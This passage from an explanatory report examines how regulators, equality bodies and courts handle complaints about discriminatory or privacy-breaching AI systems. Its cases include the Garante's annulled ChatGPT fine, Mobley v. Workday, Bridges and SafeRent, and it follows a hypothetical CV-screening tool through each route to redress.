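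Flexible rules of proof helped Pocornie get a serious answer from VU even though she had no access to Proctorio's code. But she knew something was wrong because she saw the error message on her screen. Weerts and colleagues warn that discrimination by algorithms is largely invisible to the people it affects, who may never think to complain. If the woman who scored 64 had not learned her score, she would have seen only a rejection email.

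Critics object that these bodies can't enforce their conclusions. This mattered little in the Dutch cases, because Breeze wanted to change its algorithm and VU was willing to apologise. In Australia, the department carried out many of the Ombudsman's recommendations but kept using the unlawful averaging method. Binding powers would not have changed this, because none of the eight recommendations was to stop using it. The department also might not have obeyed a non-binding report that called averaging unlawful, since officials had already gone ahead despite legal advice that it might be. Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, credits a class action in the Federal Court with ending the scheme.

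Limited technical capacity is a more serious objection for systems that use machine learning. Assessing Robodebt needed only arithmetic and a legal opinion. In the Proctorio case, the Institute had to rely on an analysis by the university the complaint was against, and in the Breeze case on the company's suspicions. Outside researchers can fill some of this gap. They supplied evidence for the Institute's February 2025 opinion that Facebook's distribution of job adverts discriminated indirectly by sex, and the Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion later that year. The European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards required less technical knowledge because it concerned openness and procedure.

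An equality body's power to obtain documents may help the woman with the CV more than its opinion would. In France, she could ask the Défenseur to request the supermarket's pass rates for men and women, with and without career breaks. If the supermarket then ignored a recommendation, she could still sue, and the Défenseur could submit its analysis to the court, as it did in 120 cases in 2025.

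## Regulators: investigations, orders and appeals

A regulator can order the supermarket to hand over evidence and change how it uses the CV tool. The regulator reaches such an order in stages, and people often report an early stage as if it were the final one.

### From complaint to appeal

Suppose the woman who scored 64 complains to a data protection authority that software rejected her and nobody explained her score. The authority can demand documents from the supermarket, and under the GDPR it can inspect the premises. It may also start a case without a complaint, for example after reading a news story.

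If the evidence points to a breach, the authority sends the supermarket its provisional findings, which set out its accusations and the reasons for them. The supermarket can reply in writing, and often at a hearing as well, and the authority may drop some or all of the accusations. Its final decision states which rules the supermarket broke and sets a remedy, such as a reprimand, an order to change the practice or a fine. The supermarket can appeal to a court. The applicant can also go to court if the authority rejects her complaint or gives her no news for three months.

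Many cases end in an agreement. In a consent order, the company accepts certain duties and a court or agency makes them binding, but the company usually admits nothing. Breaking the order can be expensive. The allegations remain unproven, however, because the regulator never had to prove them against a defence. A company may settle because it did what the regulator alleges, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

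### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

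According to the Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the regulator agreed on 11 April 2023 to suspend the emergency order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to this, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, after agreeing the content with the Garante. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

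The emergency order, based on a suspicion, therefore changed the product within a month. The Garante took another 18 months to reach findings.

### What the Garante found

The Garante sent OpenAI two formal requests for information in 2023 and a list of alleged breaches in January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing that March and at a hearing in April. The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024.

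One of the Garante's findings was that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis for training in time. Under the GDPR, an organisation must choose one of six legal grounds before it starts using personal data. OpenAI said it had relied on "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the organisation's interests against those of the people concerned. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, but the first draft of OpenAI's risk assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The document weighing the interests was undated, and OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft of that document on 24 February too.

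The missing paperwork was enough for this narrow finding because the company has to be able to prove its own compliance. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on personal data, the question most other AI companies would want answered.

The finding on transparency was broader. In March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English, and people signing up could not read it before entering their details. The policy said OpenAI used data to improve the service, but in the Garante's view an ordinary reader would not understand from this that OpenAI trained models on conversations. People who had never used ChatGPT received no notice, although OpenAI had trained its models on public web pages that might mention them. OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other documents about its work since 2016. The Garante replied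 that people with no connection to the company had no reason to look for them, which seems right.

The Garante also found that OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages and had reported the March bug to the Irish authority when it should have told the Garante directly. The campaign was also a breach, because OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview, advertisements in two papers and a web page without first agreeing them with the Garante. The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users, not their consent, to provide the service.

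| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to report the bug to the Garante | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |

The fine totalled €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. More than a third of it was for not following an order properly. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

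### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

The appeal depended on where OpenAI had its European base. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country of its main establishment. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act in its own territory.

OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's establishment. Italy's Garante had sent its list of alleged breaches three weeks earlier and would not reach a decision for another nine months.

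The Garante thought it could rule on breaches that had ended before that date and had to send Ireland only those still continuing. It considered ChatGPT's false statements about people a continuing problem, so it made no finding on them and passed the matter to Ireland. OpenAI argued that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, agreed with OpenAI and annulled the decision. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in an EU country while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only".

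The judge also had a practical reason for using the date of the final decision, which is much easier to establish than whether each breach has ended. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to settle that question before it knew whether the authority had the power to judge the breach. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which the judge took as support for using the decision date.

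Because the Garante had no power to issue the decision, the Rome court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including those on the reporting of the bug, the legal basis, transparency, age checks, the campaign and the size of the fine. So the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI of any of the alleged breaches, but the Garante's findings no longer have legal force. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls this a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but the court was not reviewing the 2023 emergency order, which had already made OpenAI change its notices and add age checks.

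A court can also annul a fine but uphold the finding that the company broke the law. In the same month, PPC Land reports, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent. The court still confirmed that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

### Who can judge the launch now?

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the Rome judgment may have left nobody able to judge ChatGPT's launch. The court took the case away from the Italian regulator but did not show how the Irish regulator could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. Their example of the danger is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. If DeepSeek gained a recognised EU establishment a month before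 the first fine, every pending case would fall.

Christakis and Monga are right that the judge left open whether Ireland can decide the case, but it isn't certain that Ireland lacks that power. According to the Board's opinion, a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, in cooperation with the old one. The Garante itself noted that the new authority can use the evidence already collected. If finished breaches transfer with the rest of the case, as the judge held, it would be odd if Ireland received the file but could not decide it. Still, OpenAI could contest Ireland's power too, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle this.

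The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, when PPC Land wrote about the case in June 2026. As of late November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment of 18 March 2026 and listed neither an appeal nor an Irish decision. This is decent evidence that there had been no public developments since the annulment, though a tracker can miss a filing. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that the Garante's decision is no longer on the regulator's website.

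The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the Commission's staff comment on products before companies launch them. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that they had promised not to after such talks.

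According to the statement, such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". But it does not name the companies or make a finding against any of them, so they have nothing to appeal and a user has little to cite. The promise may well protect more people than the Italian fine would have, because the training won't start. If a company breaks its promise, the Commission will still have to open a case and prove a breach.

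### Rite Aid, Snap and Earnest

Three other cases ended without a contested finding, in quite different ways.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 and announced a settlement at the same time. Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of Rite Aid stores used facial recognition software that compared customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

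Some of the FTC's evidence against Rite Aid required no access to the software. In five days, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, and no shoplifter could have visited them all. Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a store has 2,000 customers a day, one of whom is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches 0.5% of the others. Staff would get about ten false alerts for every correct one. A company has to count its false alerts to notice this, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not counted them.

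The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The case therefore did not depend on any of the measures of fairness between groups. The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. Rite Aid agreed to the order but said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations.

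In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy before launch, particularly for those aged 13 to 17. A final notice might have required Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had assessed those risks properly. Snap wrote a new risk assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law.

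Newspapers could accurately report in October 2023 that the ICO had provisionally found a failure, but it is wrong to cite that notice as a final finding. The ICO's conclusion concerned a document, so it doesn't establish that My AI is safe for a 13-year-old.

The third case is the closest to the CV tool. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its automated model used the loan default rate among former students of the college an applicant had attended. This can count against a reliable borrower because other people failed to repay. She said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

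Earnest did not admit the allegations, but it agreed to write rules for how it develops and uses its models, test the models for unlawful disparities, and report to the attorney general.

| Case | Main evidence | How it ended | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Alerts and staff practices | Settlement, with no admission | Five-year ban and deletion of images and models |
| Snap | Written risk assessments | No final enforcement notice | None imposed, after Snap wrote a new assessment |
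| Earnest | Lending rules and the model's inputs | Settlement, with no admission | $2.5 million, testing and reporting |

A severe remedy is therefore poor evidence that a breach was firmly established. Rite Aid was barred from using its system for five years, although no court had decided that it broke the law. The Garante found five breaches, but its entire remedy was overturned on appeal.

### The 2025 order on disparate impact

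Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest just after the federal government had turned against such cases. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under the order, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing laws on that basis and review their pending cases. According to the order, the doctrine puts pressure on employers to consider race to avoid being sued. In September 2025 the EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination, told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

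A president can tell agencies what to enforce but cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer. She must first complain to the EEOC, and when it closes her complaint, it gives her a notice that allows her to sue. But she loses the help of the agency's investigators, who might have obtained the tool's pass rates.

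States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did 11 weeks after the order. The order directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind, so state enforcement may face a challenge.

People have fewer options against organisations that receive federal money, such as many schools and hospitals. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that private individuals can't sue under the federal rules against disparate impact by race in federally funded programmes. That left only the government to enforce those rules. If it stops, a patient disadvantaged by a hospital's software may have to look for a state law or prove intentional discrimination.

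### How the AI Act will work

Under the EU's AI Act, each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems that are already on sale or in use. Anyone can complain to these authorities about a breach of the Act. The authorities must take the complaint into account, but unlike the GDPR, the Act gives the complainant no express right to go to court if they ignore it.

Such an authority could demand the CV tool's technical documentation and the data the software firm used to train and test it. It could see the source code only if it needed the code to assess compliance and other checks had proved insufficient.

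Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether a system has breached someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The Dutch equality body had no such help in the Proctorio case and had to rely on the university's own analysis. Software that monitors students during exams is on the Act's high-risk list, so a future student in Pocornie's position could benefit from these powers.

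What the authority can do about the CV tool depends on what it finds:

- If the tool breaches the Act, the authority can require the software firm to correct it, withdraw it or recall it. If the firm doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its country. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object.
- The firm may have classed the tool as low-risk, for example by saying that it only prepares the ground for a recruiter. The authority can reject that classification, make the firm comply with the high-risk rules and fine it if it chose the classification to avoid them. A tool that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the excuse should fail for software that scores applicants on their suitability for a job.
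- If the tool complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights, the authority can nevertheless require measures to remove the risk.

Of these powers, the one over compliant systems is of most interest to the rejected applicant. Suppose the CV tool meets every harmonised standard and benefits from the presumption of conformity, but marks down women who have taken time out for children. The regulator could still issue an order against the software firm, even if the firm produced its declaration of conformity. But the order would not establish that the firm had broken the Act or compensate the applicant.

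If the software firm built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, such as one that also powers chatbots, national authorities would be responsible for the tool. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, would be responsible for the model. It can demand information, test the model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the same company made both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises both.

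### What applies now

Much of this has yet to happen for hiring tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the delay to member states' slow preparations for enforcement and to the late standards.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
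| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A hiring tool already on the market by December 2027 will generally fall under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. The supermarket could therefore keep using its current CV tool for years without those duties applying, and the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law.

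The newest ban shows how legislators can turn a broad value into something an investigator can check. It covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. An investigator can test reproducibility by repeating similar requests. Deciding whether the safeguards were adequate will still take judgement, and the recitals compare them with the state of the art.

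The amending regulation also makes bias easier to investigate. Deployers, and companies whose systems are not high-risk, may now also use sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The supermarket, and Breeze for its dating app, could therefore have a legal basis for checking their own results by ethnicity. Strict safeguards still apply, and neither has to carry out the check.

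### Divided responsibility in Britain

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. If the supermarket were British, the applicant could complain to the ICO about her data and turn to the Equality and Human Rights Commission over discrimination, but neither is responsible for the CV tool as a whole. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee said that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, so some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress.

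The committee had gathered more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, who had argued in 2019 for judging AI by human rights. The committee also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a problem. In the CV case, the supermarket would be liable for a ten-point penalty that the software firm built in and may never have mentioned.

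The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026. A new regulator could take on cases that nobody handles now, but Parliament would have to define its powers carefully in relation to those of the ICO and the equality commission. The Rome case showed that if two regulators could each claim a case and the wrong one decides it, a company can defeat a fine without answering the accusations.

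## Courts: who must prove a breach and who holds the evidence

If no regulator takes up the rejected applicant's complaint, she can sue. A court can make the supermarket hand over documents, make its managers answer questions under oath and order it to pay her compensation. But she normally has to prove the breach, and most of the evidence is on the supermarket's or the software firm's computers.

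In the United States a civil case goes through several stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | What the claimant must show | What success gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading | Facts that, if true, make a breach plausible | The case continues |
| Preliminary certification of a collective | Substantial allegations that the same policy affected other people | Those people receive notice and can join |
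| Disclosure | The material is relevant, and asking for it is proportionate | She sees the evidence, unless it is privileged |
| Final certification | Evidence that one case can fairly cover the whole group | One trial for everybody |
| Expert evidence | The expert used a reliable method and applied it properly | The expert can testify |
| Summary judgment | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree with her | A trial |
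| Trial | Her claim is more likely true than not | A finding |

At the pleading stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers whether the law would then give her a remedy. The woman who scored 64 could allege, without having seen any of the CV tool's code, that it penalises career breaks. The judge could let her claim continue before anyone had checked whether the tool does this. At certification, the court decides whose claims belong in the case, and disclosure gives her evidence to examine. A finding about the tool normally requires a trial, and only around 1% of federal civil cases reach one.

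### Mobley v. Workday: can a software firm be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. More than 11,000 organisations use its software to manage staff and recruitment. Mobley alleges that he applied for over 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

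Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough facts, but let him try again. Workday argued that the laws against job discrimination did not cover it because it only sold software. That July, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Lin pointed out that those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, so Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had delegated rejecting applicants to its software.

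Lin had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a software firm sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin also saw no basis in the law for treating software differently from a person who does the same work.

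Under her reasoning, a software maker is not an agent if the employer chooses the criteria and the software only applies them, as a spreadsheet would. The supermarket chose the CV tool's cut-off of 70, but the software firm built in the ten-point penalty for career breaks, so the firm could be liable for that penalty.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data.

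A hundred rejections are a good reason to look for evidence, but they prove very little about the software. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. If his chance was only 2%, perhaps because the jobs were very competitive, about one in eight would.

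### One tool, many employers

The age claim then grew from one man to potentially millions of people. US age discrimination law lets people aged 40 or over join a collective action if they are "similarly situated". Workday objected that employers could switch its AI features on or off, that the effects would vary between employers, and that applicants had different qualifications.

In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), Lin nevertheless treated the AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Everyone the system had assessed shared the question of whether it had a disparate impact on older applicants, so their claims would succeed or fail together. Some employers might show no disparity, but disparities also differ between a large company's regions, and courts still hear those cases as a whole.

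A person belongs to the collective only if Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application since September 2020. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer must have received it or Workday must have automatically rejected the applicant. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job advert and gives a rating such as "strong" or "low". A "low" rating could count, but the parties still had to agree whether "good" or "fair" would.

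Lin also held that members need not show they would have got the job. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which is enough for someone who plans to apply again and wants the court to stop the practice. Members' qualifications could matter later, when the court decides who should receive money.

Workday's spokesperson accurately told KEYT that this was a preliminary ruling that "relies on allegations, not evidence". Lin had refused to weigh the evidence at this stage, partly because doing so could let a company gain an advantage by withholding documents until after the ruling. Preliminary certification only meant that other applicants would receive notice of the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people assessed by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024.

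### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts had already reached that conclusion. A 2017 ruling in Lin's district had held the opposite, but Workday thought *Loper Bright* had undermined that ruling. In *Loper Bright*, decided in 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

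In a 6 March order, Lin let the age claims continue. Bussing sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the age claims, however strong the evidence about the software is.

In June, Lin had allowed claims under California law to proceed but struck out new theories, including one that treated Workday as a direct employer, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. None of these rulings decided whether the software puts anyone at a disadvantage.

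### Who has the evidence about Workday's tools?

The plaintiffs have tried to get Workday's bias tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted Workday's statement that it had no record of which groups the people in one evaluation dataset belonged to. Other bias-testing data existed, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and that the purpose of the tests was to give legal advice.

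The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because a company can disclose that tests exist without disclosing their results. Customers and applicants may therefore be reassured that the tests exist but can't learn whether the tool did well. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests too. The best defence of the privilege is that companies might otherwise avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves, though a secret test helps applicants only if the company fixes the problems it finds.

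Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and PYMNTS notes that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. The plaintiffs could use such data to run their own tests, but only if they can tell which group each applicant belongs to.

The plaintiffs also wanted data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain these data from its customers on demand, so she would not order it to produce them. Some customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

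The plaintiffs won access to documents about Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants. These include EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by job category, race and sex. The reports may help show what Workday knew about disparities, but they don't record age.

Some of the gap was the plaintiffs' fault. Two days before their motion for class certification was due, Lin criticised their lawyers in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not subpoenaed any of them, and they appeared not to have downloaded some of the documents Workday had produced. Lin cancelled the deadline but questioned whether the lawyers intended to put enough resources into the case.

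The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September 2026. In its reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposes this and asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI assessed their applications. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

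If that description of the expert's work is right, the age claim has a serious weakness, because the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and prove that the tool caused it. They might estimate ages from graduation dates, as Lin suggested in 2025, but someone would still have to do the analysis. The plaintiffs are less clearly to blame for the missing proof of who was scored, because Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, what rating Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant.

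Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If employers without the feature interviewed 10% of older applicants and employers with it interviewed only 6%, the effect would be large, but 90% of older applicants would report rejection or silence in one group and 94% in the other. A collection of personal accounts could easily fail to show that difference.

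Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that they were still pending on 25 November 2026. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Bridges: a duty to find out

A British case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, shows that a claimant can win without evidence of bias. South Wales Police used cameras at public events to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this after being near the cameras twice in Cardiff, although he was not on a watchlist and nobody had stopped him. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

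Part of his case rested on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that this duty includes taking reasonable steps to find out how an authority's actions affect different groups. There was already public concern that facial recognition could be less accurate for women and ethnic minorities, but the police had never checked, themselves or through an independent expert, whether their software had this problem.

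The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, so Bridges's expert could not establish whether the software was biased. The court thought this secrecy might be understandable but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. The Dutch equality body was more lenient and excused VU Amsterdam for relying on Proctorio's assurances during the pandemic.

A witness for the police had examined 290 alerts and found that 124 of the 188 for men were false (66%), as were 84 of the 102 for women (82%). The court said these figures could not settle the matter, because nobody knew the sex or race of all the people scanned. The system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match.

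The same false alerts could suggest a bias against men or against women, depending on how many of each the cameras scanned. If they had scanned 50,000 men and 50,000 women, the false alerts would amount to 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women. If they had scanned 70,000 men and 30,000 women, the rates would be 0.18% for men and 0.28% for women.

The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone intervened. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, partly because people also make mistakes when recognising faces.

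A claimant who alleges indirect discrimination needs evidence of how a system affects groups. Under the duty, Bridges needed to show only that the police had not made reasonable enquiries, and their own account of what they had done was enough to show this. Similarly, the government lost the SyRI case without proof that its model discriminated. The court in Bridges also found that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras, and that their data protection assessment was deficient. It rejected a claim that using the cameras was disproportionate.

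A duty to investigate binds only public authorities, so it would apply to a city council that bought the CV tool but not to the supermarket. It also covers only how the authority reaches a decision, so a police force could test its software, find a disparity, consider it properly and lawfully keep using the software.

The duty can still produce useful evidence. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of facial recognition software for the South Wales and London police forces. It found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at stricter match settings, but more false alerts for black people at looser ones. A force that knows this can choose a stricter setting.

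### SafeRent: a changed product and no finding

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would pay much of her rent. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and advised the landlord's management company to reject her. She offered a reference from her landlord of 17 years, but the management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

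The plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent*, filed in 2022, alleged that SafeRent's scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the vouchers, which made missed payments less likely. Like Workday, SafeRent argued that it did not make the decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against it continue.

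The parties then settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years, it will not recommend accepting or declining applicants with vouchers, and in some products it will not show landlords these applicants' scores, unless an outside body has validated the scoring for fairness. These restrictions apply nationwide.

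The settlement's other terms may do more for future tenants than the money, because a landlord who receives no recommendation has to look at the applicant's record. But SafeRent denied breaking the law, and no court decided whether its scores were discriminatory. The judge who approved the settlement found only that it was fair to the tenants it covered. If another screening company ignores vouchers in the same way, the next applicant will have to prove her case from the beginning.

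### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes evidence easier to obtain for some people harmed by AI. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

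Suppose an app that uses AI to calculate insulin doses recommends ten times the right amount, and a patient ends up in hospital. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

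Several presumptions then help her:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the software is very complex, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that she shows it is likely.

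The manufacturer can rebut all of these. But if it withholds the app's logs, the patient no longer loses her case just because she can't explain the model.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work. According to its recitals, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. The woman who lost an interview therefore can't use the new rules to recover her lost wages or to complain of sex discrimination. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, the Directive would cover that kind of harm, but she would still have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test poorly suited to an unfair CV score.

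She would have to rely on discrimination law, and she may need the supermarket's data even to establish a prima facie case. In *Meister* (2012), a software engineer wanted to know whom an employer had hired after it twice rejected her without an interview. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law gave the engineer no right to this information, although a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one reason to presume discrimination.

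In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with rules on disclosure and causation for fault-based claims, which could have included some discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. As a result, the patient gets more help with evidence than the job applicant, even though the applicant, unlike the patient, may not know that anything went wrong.

### Strong powers and few judgments

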